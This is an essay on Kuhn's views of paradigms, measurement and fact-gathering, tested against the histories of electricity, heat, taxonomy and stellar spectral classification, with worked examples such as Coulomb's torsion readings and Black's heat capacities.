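To apply the 1962 account, one could ask a sample of researchers separately which piece of work they take as a model and which problems they would work on next, then see whether their answers agree. After the postscript, the models also have to set puzzles whose solutions most of the field would accept, including people who started out in a different camp. It isn't enough for researchers to have models they admire, since members of rival schools have those too.

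The 1976 account raises two questions about a field's theory. Can anyone in the field predict a numerical result before doing the experiment, and explain how they derived it? How far off would the result have to be before they concluded that something was wrong? A field could have excellent instruments, full agreement and a huge store of observations, and still be unable to answer these questions.

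Having a paradigm and being mathematical are separate requirements. Electricity around 1760 had a paradigm, or was rapidly getting one, without much mathematics. Optics before Newton had used geometry since antiquity to describe well where light goes, but it had no paradigm, and rival schools disagreed about what light is.

Still, a field would have trouble passing the test of 1976 without some shared standards, at least for how closely predictions should match results. In a 1961 paper on measurement, which Schuster also discusses, Kuhn argued that scientists learn from their training how closely theory and experiment ought to agree in their field. A discrepancy that would worry an astronomer might delight a chemist. So if the members of a young field have no common training, one group may announce a refined prediction and another may dismiss it as a rough guess, and neither is mistaken by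 its own standards.

The two diagnoses suggest different next steps for researchers who catalogue neural network circuits. If they lack a paradigm, one explanation so successful that rival groups all want to imitate it would help more than another thousand entries. If they lack mathematics, they have to find out which quantities are worth measuring and how they depend on one another, and a large stock of carefully described circuits might be what they need to do that.

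## How did electricity and heat become mathematical sciences?

Before electricity and heat could have mathematical theories, somebody had to work out which quantities were worth measuring. Stephen Gray experimented on electrical conduction in 1729, but Siméon Denis Poisson did not present his theory of charged conductors until 1812. For heat, about a century passed between Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit's reliable thermometers and the equation Joseph Fourier published in 1822. The two histories are also a test of Kuhn's 1961 claim that people seldom find laws by collecting numbers without a theory.

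### From a thread to a jar

Gray, a retired English dyer, had put corks in the ends of a glass tube to keep out dust. When he rubbed the tube, a feather flew to the cork, which he hadn't rubbed. To find out how far the effect would travel, he and his friend Granville Wheler sent it along several hundred feet of thread. They hung the thread from silk, thinking that such a thin support would let little of the electricity escape. When the silk broke, they replaced it with equally thin brass wire, and the effect disappeared. The material of the support mattered because some materials conduct electricity and others insulate.

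No theory led Gray to expect this. He found it by following up an accident. All later electrical measurement depended on it, because nobody can measure the charge on a body while that charge is leaking into the table.

In Paris in 1733, Charles Du Fay let a scrap of gold leaf touch a rubbed glass tube, and the leaf floated away. He expected any other electrified body to repel it too, but when he brought up rubbed resin, the leaf flew towards it. After trying many more materials, he concluded that there are two electricities, one typical of glass and the other of resin. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract. The historian Friedrich Steinle treats this work as systematic exploration without a settled theory. Du Fay's rule gave the direction of the force but not its size.

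The inventors of the Leyden jar had a partly wrong theory of electricity. Ewald von Kleist in 1745, and Pieter van Musschenbroek's laboratory in Leiden a few months later, tried to collect electricity in a glass vessel as if it were a liquid. Water conducts electricity and glass doesn't, so they expected a glass bottle of water to hold it. Their theory also implied that the bottle should stand on an insulator to stop leaks. But the bottle stored a large charge only if somebody held it in one hand, and he got a violent shock when he touched the wire in its neck with the other.

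Benjamin Franklin explained why the hand mattered. He supposed that every body normally contains a certain amount of a single electrical fluid, and that a positive body has more than this amount and a negative body less. When an experimenter forces 10 units into the jar, the extra fluid inside drives 10 units off the outer surface, through the hand and into the ground. The inside is then at +10 and the outside at −10, so the jar as a whole contains no more fluid than before. If the jar stands on wax, the fluid on the outside can't leave, so hardly any can enter the inside. Franklin also found that a charged jar still gave a shock after he poured out the water and refilled it with fresh water, so the charge had stayed with the glass.

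Thinking of the Leyden jar as a bottle of electricity gave people a good reason to build it, but that description was wrong. Franklin added the rule that one body gains exactly as much electricity as another loses, so Du Fay's two electricities became plus and minus. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed returning to two fluids, and according to *The Route to Normal Science* electricians stayed divided over this for many years. But they soon agreed that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both camps went on using Franklin's results.

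### Forces between particles

Franklin couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, since both are short of the fluid that was supposed to cause the repulsion. Franz Aepinus, a German physicist in St Petersburg, found an answer in 1759 by treating electricity as a set of forces acting across space, as Newton had treated gravity.

His argument is easy to follow in modern notation. Suppose that two bodies contain amounts *M*₁ and *M*₂ of ordinary matter, in units such that each needs the same amount of fluid to be neutral. Give them extra fluid *q*₁ and *q*₂, which is negative if fluid is missing. Fluid repels fluid, and fluid attracts matter. At a fixed distance, counting repulsion as positive, the total force is proportional to

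$$(M_1+q_1)(M_2+q_2)-(M_1+q_1)M_2-M_1(M_2+q_2)=q_1q_2-M_1M_2$$

For two neutral bodies both *q*'s are zero, so the formula gives an attraction of *M*₁*M*₂, but electricians saw no such attraction. Aepinus therefore added a repulsion between the matter in the two bodies that cancels this attraction. This leaves *q*₁*q*₂, which is positive when both charges are negative, so two negative bodies repel.

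Aepinus reasoned mathematically about electricity with hardly any measurements. He didn't know how the force changes with distance, so he could often predict its direction but not its strength.

Franklin had lowered a cork on a silk thread into an electrified silver can and found that the sides of the can didn't attract it, but he couldn't explain why. In 1767 Joseph Priestley saw a similarity to Newton's proof that if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, a hollow shell exerts no net pull on a body inside it. Priestley inferred that electricity follows the same law. Martínez (2006), in *Replication of Coulomb's Torsion Balance Experiment*, names Priestley and Henry Cavendish among those who argued for an inverse-square law, and both did so before Charles-Augustin Coulomb's measurements.

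### Coulomb's three readings

Coulomb was a French military engineer who had worked on fortifications, friction and compass needles. In 1784 he reported that a metal wire resists twisting with a force proportional to the angle of twist. He could therefore measure very small forces by hanging an object from a thin wire and reading off the angle.

*Coulomb's Memoirs on Torsion, Electricity, and Magnetism Translated into English* (Assis and Bucciarelli, 2023) includes the 1785 memoir in which Coulomb applied his torsion method to electricity. A silver wire about 76 cm long hung inside a glass case and carried a light horizontal needle with a small pith ball at one end. Twisting the wire a full turn took a force equal to the weight of about a sixth of a milligram. Coulomb placed a second, fixed ball against the first. When he touched them with a charged pin, the movable ball sprang away. He could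 then push it back by turning a knob at the top of the wire.

The repulsion twists the wire at the bottom and the knob twists it the opposite way at the top, so the total twist is the sum of the two angles. Coulomb published three readings:

| Reading | Separation of the balls | Turn of the knob | Total twist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36° | 0° | 36° |
| 2 | 18° | 126° | 144° |
| 3 | 8.5° | 567° | 575.5° |

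Between readings 1 and 2 the separation halves and the twist quadruples, from 36° to 144°. Between readings 2 and 3 the separation roughly halves again, and the twist again becomes about four times as great (4 × 144 = 576). A force that quadruples when the distance halves varies as one over the distance squared. If the force had varied as one over the distance, the second twist would have been 72°, and if it had varied as one over the distance cubed, 288°.

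To see how closely the readings fit, suppose that the force varies as 1/*d*ⁿ and solve for *n*:

$$n=\frac{\log(\text{ratio of twists})}{\log(\text{ratio of separations})}$$

Readings 1 and 2 give an exponent of log 4 / log 2, or exactly 2. Readings 2 and 3 give about 1.85. Martínez allows for the ball's movement along an arc and gets 1.98 and 1.84, which average 1.91. The shortfall comes from half a degree in the last reading, where a separation of 9° would have fitted the law almost perfectly.

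Coulomb acknowledged that he couldn't fix the needle's resting position to better than 2 or 3 degrees and that the balls slowly lost charge. He took all three readings within two minutes and judged the loss small enough to ignore.

Coulomb found attraction harder to measure. As two oppositely charged balls approach each other, their attraction can grow faster than the wire's resistance to twisting, so that they snap together. He got some results this way, but published figures only from another method. He hung a small charged disc near a large globe of opposite charge and timed its swings. A stronger pull makes the disc swing faster, and under an inverse-square law the time for 15 swings should be proportional to the disc's distance from the centre of the globe. At 9, 18 and 24 inches, he expected times in the proportion 20, 40 and 54, and measured 20, 41 and 60 seconds.

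The last figure, 60 seconds, was a tenth too high. Coulomb pointed out that the trials had taken almost four minutes and the electricity was losing a fortieth of its strength every minute. Correcting for this loss reduced the figure to 57 seconds. He accepted the remaining gap of about a twentieth and concluded that attraction follows the same law as repulsion.

### Did Coulomb really get those numbers?

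Peter Heering rebuilt the balance at the University of Oldenburg and reported in 1992 that he couldn't reproduce Coulomb's results. He needed six months of daily work to make the apparatus stable. Even then, the charged ball kept wandering by two or three degrees, mainly because of charge on the experimenter's body. One series of his measurements gives an average exponent of about 1.28. Heering came close to Coulomb's law only after he shielded the balance with a wire cage, which Coulomb never mentioned. He concluded that Coulomb had probably reached the law by theoretical reasoning and not from these measurements.

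Martínez built another balance. Over one summer, his trials gave exponents from about 1.1 to 1.9, and some of the better ones came after he changed the wire and how he clamped it. He concluded that Coulomb's numbers were genuine and typical. Shech and Hatleback tried in 2014 but could not reproduce Coulomb's published results, which they thought were atypical. Assis once agreed with Heering but changed his mind. He suggests that Coulomb's glass case may have conducted electricity well enough to act as a shield, though nobody can test this because the original balances no longer exist.

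A better argument for Coulomb comes from his later work, in which he used the balance to measure how charge spreads over two metal spheres of different sizes when they touch. Nobody could calculate the answer properly at the time, so he couldn't have adjusted his results to fit. Poisson did the calculation more than twenty years later, and Assis and Bucciarelli report that it differed from Coulomb's measurements by only a few per cent. Coulomb could evidently measure small electrical forces well, though he may still have chosen his three best readings for his 1785 memoir.

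Poisson's calculation was also the kind of theory Kuhn had in mind in 1976 when he asked for refined predictions. It starts from a force law and the shape of the conductors, and gives the density of charge at each point on their surfaces. The electricians had supplied the facts about conduction and charge, and Poisson took his main mathematical tool, the potential function, from Pierre-Simon Laplace's astronomical work on gravity.

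### Why a thermometer doesn't measure heat

Bacon included wool in his list of hot things, which is understandable because wool feels warmer than iron in a cold room. But a thermometer shows that both are at the same temperature. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black taught his students that a thousand different materials left together in a room without a fire will all reach the same temperature. He wrote that "we owe the discovery entirely to the thermometer" in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, which John Robison published from Black's manuscripts in 1803.

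But people disagreed about what the equal readings meant. The Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave thought that bodies at the same temperature contain the same amount of heat per cubic foot, whether they are made of gold or feathers. Musschenbroek agreed. A more common view was that the heat needed to warm a body by a given number of degrees depends on how much matter it contains.

Boerhaave had asked Fahrenheit to mix hot and cold liquids and record the results. When Fahrenheit mixed equal amounts of hot and cold water, the temperature settled halfway between the two. But when he mixed mercury with water, he needed three measures of mercury to two of water to get the halfway temperature.

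Black turned this finding into an example with round numbers. Take one measure of water at 100° and an equal measure of mercury at 150°. If heat depended on volume, the mixture would settle at 125°. If it depended on the amount of matter, the mercury would dominate, because it is more than 13 times as dense as water:

$$\frac{1\times100+13\times150}{14}\approx146°$$

The mixture settles at 120°, below both predictions. The mercury has cooled by 30° but the water has warmed by only 20°, so if degrees measured the amount of heat, ten degrees of heat would have disappeared.

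If the water is the hotter liquid instead, the mixture settles at 130°. The water cools by 20° and the mercury warms by 30°. Since the mercury gains ten degrees more than the water loses, degrees can't be what passes from one liquid to the other.

Black's solution was to separate the quantity of heat from the temperature. He assumed that the water gains exactly the quantity of heat that the mercury loses, and that each substance needs its own amount to warm by one degree. This amount is its *capacity* for heat, and the capacity of a given weight is now called specific heat. If a measure of water has a capacity of 1 and a measure of mercury has a capacity of *c*, then

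$$c\times30=1\times20,\qquad c=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

The same value fits the mixture in which the water was hotter. The missing degrees are no longer a problem, because it takes less heat to warm mercury by one degree than to warm water by one degree.

Fahrenheit's mixing results weren't very accurate. Mercury's heat capacity is slightly less than half that of an equal volume of water by modern values, so Black's mixture would really settle at about 116°. Black's distinction still holds, because any result other than 125° shows that equal volumes of the two liquids need different amounts of heat for the same rise in temperature.

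The distinction also explained some older measurements. George Martine, a Scottish physician, had set equal volumes of water and mercury in front of a fire. People expected the mercury to warm 13 or 14 times more slowly than the water, because of its density, but it warmed almost twice as fast. Black says this had seemed "very surprising and unaccountable". If both liquids take in heat at the same rate, the mercury warms faster because it needs less heat than the same volume of water for each degree of warming.

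### From melting snow to Fourier's equation

Black's other discovery was that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting any warmer. People believed that once ice reached its melting point, a little more heat would melt it. Black objected that a whole snowfield would then melt within minutes of a thaw and the floods would sweep everything away. But everybody had seen snow last for weeks in warm weather, and ice-houses kept ice until the end of summer.

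To test this, he put a lump of ice into an equal quantity of water at 176° Fahrenheit, which *Revisiting Black's Experiments on the Latent Heats of Water* (2002) gives as 80 °C. When the ice had melted, the water was at its freezing point. So melting a piece of ice takes about as much heat as warming the same weight of water by 80 °C, a result close to the modern value. Black called this hidden heat *latent*.

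Latent heat also explained an oddity that Fahrenheit had reported. Water in a small, still vessel can stay liquid several degrees below its freezing point. Shaking the vessel makes part of the water freeze at once, and the temperature jumps to the freezing point. The old theory held that water freezes because it loses a little more heat, so it shouldn't get warmer as it freezes. In Black's theory, the warming comes from the latent heat that the water releases as it turns to ice.

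In the winter of 1782–83, Antoine Lavoisier and Laplace used latent heat to build a measuring instrument, the *ice calorimeter*. They put a hot object in a chamber surrounded by ice, with an outer jacket of ice to keep out the warmth of the room. Then they weighed the water that ran out of the inner layer. Suppose, with round numbers, that 1,000 grams of iron at 100 °C melts 140 grams of ice while cooling to 0 °C. In units where water has a specific heat of 1,

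$$1000\times c\times100=140\times80,\qquad c\approx0.11$$

So iron needs about a ninth as much heat as the same weight of water to warm by the same amount. Lavoisier and Laplace could also measure the heat given off by things they couldn't mix with water, such as a live guinea pig. They left open whether heat is a fluid or a motion of particles, because the calculation is the same either way.

Fourier wanted to know how temperature changes from place to place inside a solid. Imagine a metal bar cut into thin slices. Heat flows between neighbouring slices in proportion to the difference in their temperatures. If three slices in a row are at 10°, 20° and 40°, the middle one gains heat in proportion to 20 and loses it in proportion to 10, so it warms up. At 10°, 20° and 30° it would gain as much as it loses and stay the same. For very thin slices this becomes

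$$C\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial t}=K\,\frac{\partial^2T}{\partial x^2}$$

*T* is the temperature, *t* the time and *x* the position along the bar. *K* measures how easily the metal conducts heat, and *C* is the heat capacity of a unit of volume. The equation incorporates Black's distinction, because the right side describes heat flowing in and out, the left side describes temperature, and *C* converts one into the other. Given the starting temperatures and what happens at the ends of the bar, a mathematician can calculate the temperature of any slice at any later time.

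### Kuhn on what measurement is for

In "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science" (1961), Kuhn argued that textbooks misrepresent how measurements relate to laws. He thought that the law usually led to the measurements, though a student who sees the two side by side supposes that the law was derived from the measurements. He agreed that scientists should try to make their science quantitative but denied that this goal "can be effectively sought by measuring" (quoted in Callahan, 2016, *Measurement is not the way to make a science quantitative*).

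Kuhn's reason was that useful numbers are hard to get. Fisher's *Kuhn and Measurement* quotes him as saying that scientists often can't get numbers that fit a theory well "until they know what numbers they should be making nature yield." An experimenter has to decide what to measure, which disturbances to remove and which corrections to make. Without a theory, he can't tell whether an irregular result comes from nature or from a draught in the room.

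In the chapter after *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn says that experimenters before Coulomb had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb designed his apparatus to isolate the force between particles of electrical fluid, which he could hope would depend simply on distance. He used small balls some way apart because when large bodies are close together, their charges shift and each part acts on every other.

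Coulomb's knob settings also suggest that he knew which numbers he was trying to get before he took the readings. Martínez notices that they are just what somebody would choose to test an inverse-square law. Starting from 36°, an experimenter who wants four times the twist at half the separation should turn the knob to 4 × 36 − 18 = 126°. For sixteen times the twist at a quarter of the separation, he should turn it to 16 × 36 − 9 = 567°. Coulomb used both settings.

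Other experimenters who measured electrical forces got different laws. Paul Louis Simon in Berlin used a different apparatus and concluded that the repulsion varies as one over the distance. His charged spheres were close together, so each rearranged the charge on the other, and nobody could yet calculate that effect. In 1823 Ludwig Kämtz got an exponent of 1.2 from a torsion balance, and later admitted that the instrument was too small. If these experimenters had pooled their numbers without a theory to sort them, they would have had no reason to settle on an exponent of 2.

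If experimenters trust an apparatus because it gives the expected answer, they can never find out that the answer is wrong. Bokulich and Bocchi explain how Kuhn dealt with this problem in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*. His joking "fifth law" was that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result". Scientists settle for what he called reasonable agreement by the standards of their own field, which ranged from agreement to six or eight digits in the study of spectra to agreement within a factor of ten in parts of the theory of stars. Most discrepancies disappear when somebody improves the experiment or the calculation, but a theory gets into trouble when some survive every attempt.

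Coulomb knew how fast the charge was leaking, so he had a reason to correct 60 seconds to 57 apart from making the data fit. Poisson's work provided a stronger check, because the measurements existed long before the predictions.

The history of heat fits Kuhn's claim less well. People could discover that everything in a room comes to the same temperature with a good thermometer and patience, without a theory of heat. Measurements also led Black to a law. Fahrenheit's mixing results came decades before anybody understood them, and Black says that Boerhaave's account of them first suggested to him that capacity for heat isn't proportional to the quantity of matter.

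The measurements alone didn't make heat a mathematical science, though. Boerhaave had the same results as Black, but concluded that heat is distributed by volume, which the results contradict. Black got further because he assumed that one liquid gains the heat that the other loses. Kuhn was right that an idea was needed to interpret the measurements, but in this case the measurements came first and the idea was modest.

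Coulomb's own work contains a further exception. When he measured how an electrified body loses its charge, he found that the charge decays exponentially. According to Assis and Bucciarelli, nobody had predicted such a law for electricity. He could find it by measuring because he already had a balance he trusted and a force law that let him convert its readings into quantities of charge. Kuhn's claim therefore seems strongest for the first quantitative laws in a field, because once people can measure one quantity reliably, they can discover further laws by measuring.

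The ideas that made measurement useful in these two fields were mostly rules for keeping track of quantities. Franklin assumed that one body gains the electricity another loses, and Black assumed the same about heat. Both rules could be used without knowing what electricity or heat is. Electricians measured the electric force without having settled whether there were one or two fluids, and Fourier's equation remained in use after physicists stopped believing that heat is a fluid.

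### What became of the collected facts

Later theorists used some of the facts that earlier people had collected, reinterpreted others and dropped the rest. These are some examples from the two fields:

| Collected fact | What later theorists did with it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Silk insulates and brass conducts | Used it | Every charge measurement depends on it |
| A charged can doesn't attract a cork inside it | Used it | It follows from the inverse-square law |
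| Snow melts slowly | Used it | It was evidence for latent heat |
| Glass and resin have different electricities | Reinterpreted it | The two kinds became plus and minus |
| A bottle of water can store electricity | Reinterpreted it | The charges sit on opposite sides of the glass |
| Three measures of mercury match two of water | Reinterpreted it | It became a comparison of heat capacities |
| Very cold water warms up as it freezes | Reinterpreted it | The ice gives up latent heat |
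| Wool is hot | Dropped it | Wool only slows the loss of heat from the hand |
| Medicines can pass through electrified glass | Dropped it | Other experimenters couldn't confirm it |
| Some materials electrify more readily than others when rubbed | Mostly set it aside | Coulomb and Poisson didn't need to know how a body got its charge |

The reinterpreted facts are the most interesting, because a collector could record them accurately while misunderstanding them. Fahrenheit's note that the thermometer jumped was useful to Black because it described what the instrument did. If Fahrenheit had written only that the water froze because it lost a little more heat, as the theory of his day implied, Black would have had nothing to reinterpret.

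A large collection of facts may do little to advance a theory. Starting with William Gilbert in 1600, electricians drew up long lists of materials that attract light objects when rubbed. The lists were largely correct, but they contributed little to the force law, and physicists were still arguing in the twenty-first century about why rubbing charges things.

Theorists also went back to facts they had set aside. Bacon had listed violently rubbed bodies among hot things. People who thought of heat as a fluid could explain mixing and melting well, but they struggled to explain where the heat of friction came from. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much mechanical work it takes to produce a given amount of heat by friction, and physicists made that relation a foundation of the theory of energy.

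## Was Kuhn right about collecting facts without a theory?

Kuhn's account of early fact-gathering leaves little room for anything between following a theory and collecting whatever facts are easiest to find. Friedrich Steinle, in *Entering New Fields* (1997), argued that experimenters do some of their most important work in between, through what he called *exploratory experimentation*. They have no settled theory, and perhaps not even the right words for what they see, so they vary the conditions systematically until they find regularities and can form concepts to describe them.

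### How Du Fay explored

Charles Du Fay worked this way when he arrived at his two electricities. Electricians kept a long list of materials that attract light objects after rubbing, and a second list of materials that don't. Du Fay ran the royal botanical garden in Paris, so he had an unusually large stock of things to test. He also knew of reports that warmth and dryness help, and he took both to extremes. Many materials then moved from the second list to the first. He concluded that anything he could rub, except metals, would become electric if it was warm and dry enough. People had been adding to the lists for over a century without finding this out.

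He had more trouble with attraction and repulsion. He varied how he electrified a body and how strongly, its size and material, what it stood on, and what else was nearby. At first he found a rule for only one situation, in which an electrified body attracts an unelectrified one, electrifies it, and then repels it. He wrote that he was prodigiously disconcerted when the gold leaf flew towards rubbed resin, but this gave him a reason to look further into the effect of the material.

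Nobody could have designed an experiment to test for two electricities before somebody had thought of them. Steinle (2016), in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, therefore separates concepts and empirical laws from theories. Classifying plants by their form, for example, differs from speculating about a life force. Du Fay knew the theories of his day, which explained electricity by invisible streams of matter, but he thought it hopeless to look for causes before he had reduced the facts to a few simple principles. This made his distinction between two electricities easy to adopt, because electricians who disagreed about the hidden cause could all use it. By 1739 Musschenbroek's textbook was presenting it as something learned from experience.

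Kuhn could reply that Du Fay was no casual collector. He started with two long lists and two conditions worth varying, all from people who had collected less carefully. Some of his guidance also came from outside the study of electricity. Bycroft (2013), in *Wonders in the Academy*, argues that Du Fay valued strange facts because they could reveal new regularities and correct hypotheses, and that he shared interests such as alchemy and the production of large amounts of data with other chemists at the Paris Academy. In 1730 Du Fay studied the Bologna stone, a famous curiosity that glows in the dark after exposure to light. He showed that chemists could make almost any material do the same, and three years later he did something very similar with electricity.

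So Kuhn was right that a collector's guidance often comes from elsewhere. But he gave no reason to expect such guidance to lead to the facts that matter. Du Fay's habit of checking whether a seemingly rare property is common would be useful in almost any field.

### One compass needle, two theories

Steinle's main case is electromagnetism. In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire carrying an electric current deflects a compass needle. Other researchers repeated the experiment easily but struggled to describe it. The needle turns crosswise to the wire, so "attraction" and "repulsion" didn't seem to fit. Some reports took half a page to give the positions of the battery, wire, needle and experimenter, and the description covered only that one arrangement.

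In Paris, André-Marie Ampère explored the effect for about three weeks before he had a definite research programme. Michael Faraday did the same in London over four months the following year. Steinle finds that they worked in similar ways while forming their concepts but ended up with incompatible ones. Ampère described forces acting at a distance between tiny elements of current, while Faraday described lines of force and allowed no action at a distance. In the second half of the century, physicists were still arguing over the theories that grew out of these two approaches.

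This supports Kuhn's view. Each man developed a vocabulary through systematic exploration, but the two vocabularies differed, even though each man knew at least something of what the other was doing. Kuhn's complaint about the early schools was largely that they couldn't combine their results, and systematic exploration doesn't solve that problem.

However, electricity was no longer a young field when Ampère and Faraday studied it. It already had Franklin's theory, Coulomb's law and Poisson's mathematics. People explore whenever they meet an effect that their concepts don't cover, and this can happen in a mature science. After Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller discovered a new family of superconductors in 1986, laboratories spent years varying the materials because theory gave them little help. Elliott (2007) uses nanotechnology as another case. Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological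 significance of exploratory experimentation*, apply the idea to searches for new physics at the Large Hadron Collider, and argue that an experiment's aims and context make it exploratory, rather than any feature of the experiment itself. Exploratory work is therefore poor evidence that a field lacks a paradigm.

Kuhn might not have found much of this surprising. *Challenging Established Concepts* (Steinle, 2002) begins with a passage from the immunologist Ludwik Fleck on how experiments are less well defined the newer the field is. In the preface to *Structure*, Kuhn acknowledged that Fleck's 1935 book had anticipated many of his own ideas.

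### Does experiment have a life of its own?

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experiments don't exist only to serve theories. He thought Kuhn shared the usual bias towards theory, and Klein repeats Hacking's evidence. A colleague of Hacking's wrote two entries for a dictionary of scientific biography, one on the theoretical physicist Fritz London and one on his brother Heinz, an experimenter. Kuhn, the editor, welcomed the entry on Fritz but sent back the one on Heinz to be shortened.

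One of Hacking's examples is William Herschel, who was observing the sun through coloured filters around 1800 when he noticed that some let through more heat than others. He spread sunlight into a spectrum, moved thermometers along it, and found that the readings rose even beyond the red end, where he could see no light. He first thought, correctly, that this invisible heat was the same kind of thing as light, and later decided that it wasn't, but his thermometer readings were equally good under either view.

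The example shows that an experimental result can survive a change of theory, which Kuhn's 1962 book makes hard to explain. But Herschel still relied on earlier work. Newton had taught people to make a spectrum with a prism, and Herschel could buy a reliable thermometer. An experiment can be independent of any theory about its subject and still depend heavily on what earlier scientists learned about the equipment.

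### Were the experimental fields really behind?

Klein also objects to the 1976 essay in which Kuhn called the early Baconian sciences underdeveloped. She thinks his contrast between the classical and Baconian sciences included a value judgement, because only the classical sciences met his standard for proper science. His compromise between Merton and Hall therefore limited the influence of crafts and commerce to fields that supposedly weren't yet proper sciences.

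Kuhn did at least state his test, which was whether a field made refined predictions, and electricity in 1700 plainly failed it. But he chose a test that favours fields like astronomy. If he had counted the new effects that people could produce at will, the electricians of 1750 would have looked very successful. Klein's objection applies most clearly to Kuhn's remark that the experimental fields added little to the understanding of nature in the seventeenth century. By 1700 experimenters had shown that air has weight and that a bell becomes almost inaudible when somebody pumps the air out of the jar around it. These seem like real additions to mechanical knowledge, even though they came without a refined theory.

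Pickstone admires the essay but doubts that mathematics is the right measure of a science's maturity. Many of the sciences that took shape around 1800 used hardly any. Geologists worked out the order of rock layers, and anatomists analysed the body into tissues. In Pickstone's account, researchers in each of these sciences found its basic elements, as the chemists had, and explained their subject in terms of them. The French anatomist Georges Cuvier related the parts of an animal by their functions, and without using equations his followers could predict parts they had not yet found.

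Pickstone also holds that later ways of working don't replace earlier ones. Naturalists described and classified more species in the nineteenth century than ever before, and a chemist who explains compounds by their elements still needs somebody to describe and sort the compounds. If he is right, a field still needs its catalogue after it gets a theory, though it may reorganise the catalogue around the theory's elements.

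Pickstone's examples count more against Kuhn's 1976 test than against his 1962 claim. Pickstone himself says that most of Kuhn's paradigms look like new programmes of analysis, and Cuvier's anatomy would qualify as a paradigm. It gave a group of researchers a model to follow and plenty of problems to solve, so it had what Kuhn asked for in 1962, though it lacked the mathematics.

Pickstone and Schuster both think Kuhn's essay leaves out natural philosophy, which also bears on his 1962 claim about early fact-gathering. A craftsman could rub glass without having to describe what was happening, but an electrician who said that an "effluvium" was streaming out of the glass was using a general theory of matter. If Schuster is right that early experimenters usually talked this way, hardly any of them were collecting facts without a theory.

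Kuhn had already listed metaphysics among the outside sources of guidance, so he could accept most of this. Schuster's argument is harder to reconcile with Steinle's, since Du Fay deliberately kept the streams of matter out of his rule. Perhaps experimenters took their first vocabulary from natural philosophy and then replaced some of it through exploration. That would explain why Du Fay's two electricities outlasted the effluvia.

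### Sorting species before Darwin

Naturalists had been classifying species systematically for more than a century when Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In 1735 Carl Linnaeus had sorted flowering plants mainly by counting their stamens, though he knew this method was artificial and sometimes put unlike plants together. Later naturalists compared many features at once. They came to agree on many groups, arranged inside larger groups, but not on why living things fell into this pattern, which Linnaeus had believed God created.

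Darwin explained the pattern by branching descent. Species in the same small group share a more recent ancestor than species that share only a large group. He could also explain why features closely tied to an animal's way of life are poor guides to classification, which naturalists had learned by experience. A whale is shaped like a fish because it swims, and Linnaeus listed whales as fish until he moved them to the mammals in 1758. Features that have little to do with an animal's present habits are more likely to come from its ancestors.

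The naturalists successfully collected facts without the theory that eventually explained them, and often with a mistaken one. They could do this because they treated some facts as more relevant than others. They had rules of comparison, and they kept specimens in museums where a sceptic could look again. Darwin spent eight years classifying barnacles.

Kuhn's best defence is that the naturalists did have a paradigm. Linnaeus's books were a concrete achievement that other people took as a model, which fits Kuhn's definition of a paradigm. But if so, a paradigm can be a model of good description without explaining the things described.

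Biology is also a good case for separating a shared paradigm from mathematics. The *Origin* contains almost no mathematics, yet within about twenty years most naturalists accepted that species share common ancestors. They were much slower to accept natural selection as the main cause of change, partly because of a problem about inheritance. Many people assumed that a child is roughly the average of its parents. Suppose that this is exactly true, that parents pair at random, and that some trait has variance σ² (a measure of how much individuals differ). The variance among the children is then

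$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{X+Y}{2}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma^2}{4}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

where *X* and *Y* are the parents' values. Half the variation disappears in every generation. After ten generations less than a thousandth would remain, and selection would have almost nothing to work on.

Gregor Mendel's discovery that inherited factors don't blend removed the difficulty. In 1908 G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg showed that random mating alone leaves the proportions of these factors unchanged. By the early 1930s Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright had built a mathematical theory of selection on this foundation. Biologists had already accepted evolution without mathematics, but they needed this theory before they accepted Darwin's mechanism for it.

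### Sorting stars before Saha

The Henry Draper Catalogue looks like an even better counterexample to Kuhn. Draper photographed the spectra of stars, and after his death his widow paid the Harvard observatory to continue the work. A star's spectrum is its light spread out into colours, with dark lines across it. In 1890 Williamina Fleming sorted about 10,000 stars into lettered classes, with A for the strongest hydrogen lines. Annie Jump Cannon later dropped most of the letters and rearranged the rest as O, B, A, F, G, K, M, so that the pattern of lines changed gradually from one class to the next. Harvard published her classification of 225,300 stars between 1918 and 1924.

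The order was puzzling because hydrogen lines get stronger from O to A and then fade towards M. If the strength of the lines showed how much hydrogen a star contained, stars would differ enormously in composition. Astronomers suspected that temperature was involved, because the stars' colours run from blue to red along the sequence, but they couldn't explain why the lines strengthened and then faded.

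In 1920 the Indian physicist Meghnad Saha published an equation for the proportion of atoms in a hot gas that have lost an electron. For hydrogen, if that proportion is *x*, it is

$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{1}{n_e}\left(\frac{2\pi mkT}{h^2}\right)^{3/2}e^{-13.6\,\mathrm{eV}/kT}$$

*T* is the temperature, *n*ₑ the number of free electrons per unit volume, *m* the mass of an electron, and *k* and *h* are constants of nature. The 13.6 electronvolts are the energy needed to remove the electron.

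A hydrogen atom can produce the visible dark lines only if it still has its electron and the electron is in the second energy level. Heating the gas lifts more electrons to that level, but it also strips more of them away. This simplified calculation assumes 1.45 × 10²⁰ free electrons per cubic metre in each star:

| Temperature | Typical class | Atoms that keep their electron | Of these, in the second level | Of all hydrogen atoms, able to make the lines |
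|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,800 K | G | Nearly all | 1 in 180 million | 1 in 180 million |
| 10,000 K | A | About 30% | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 115,000 |
| 20,000 K | B | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 1.6 million |

Hydrogen lines should therefore be strongest near class A, as they are in the catalogue, even if every star contains the same share of hydrogen. In her 1925 thesis, Cecilia Payne combined Saha's theory with Harvard's photographs to put the classes on a temperature scale. She found that most stars have much the same composition. Her figures also implied, correctly, that stars are mostly hydrogen and helium, but she dismissed this result as probably not real after the astronomer Henry Norris Russell objected.

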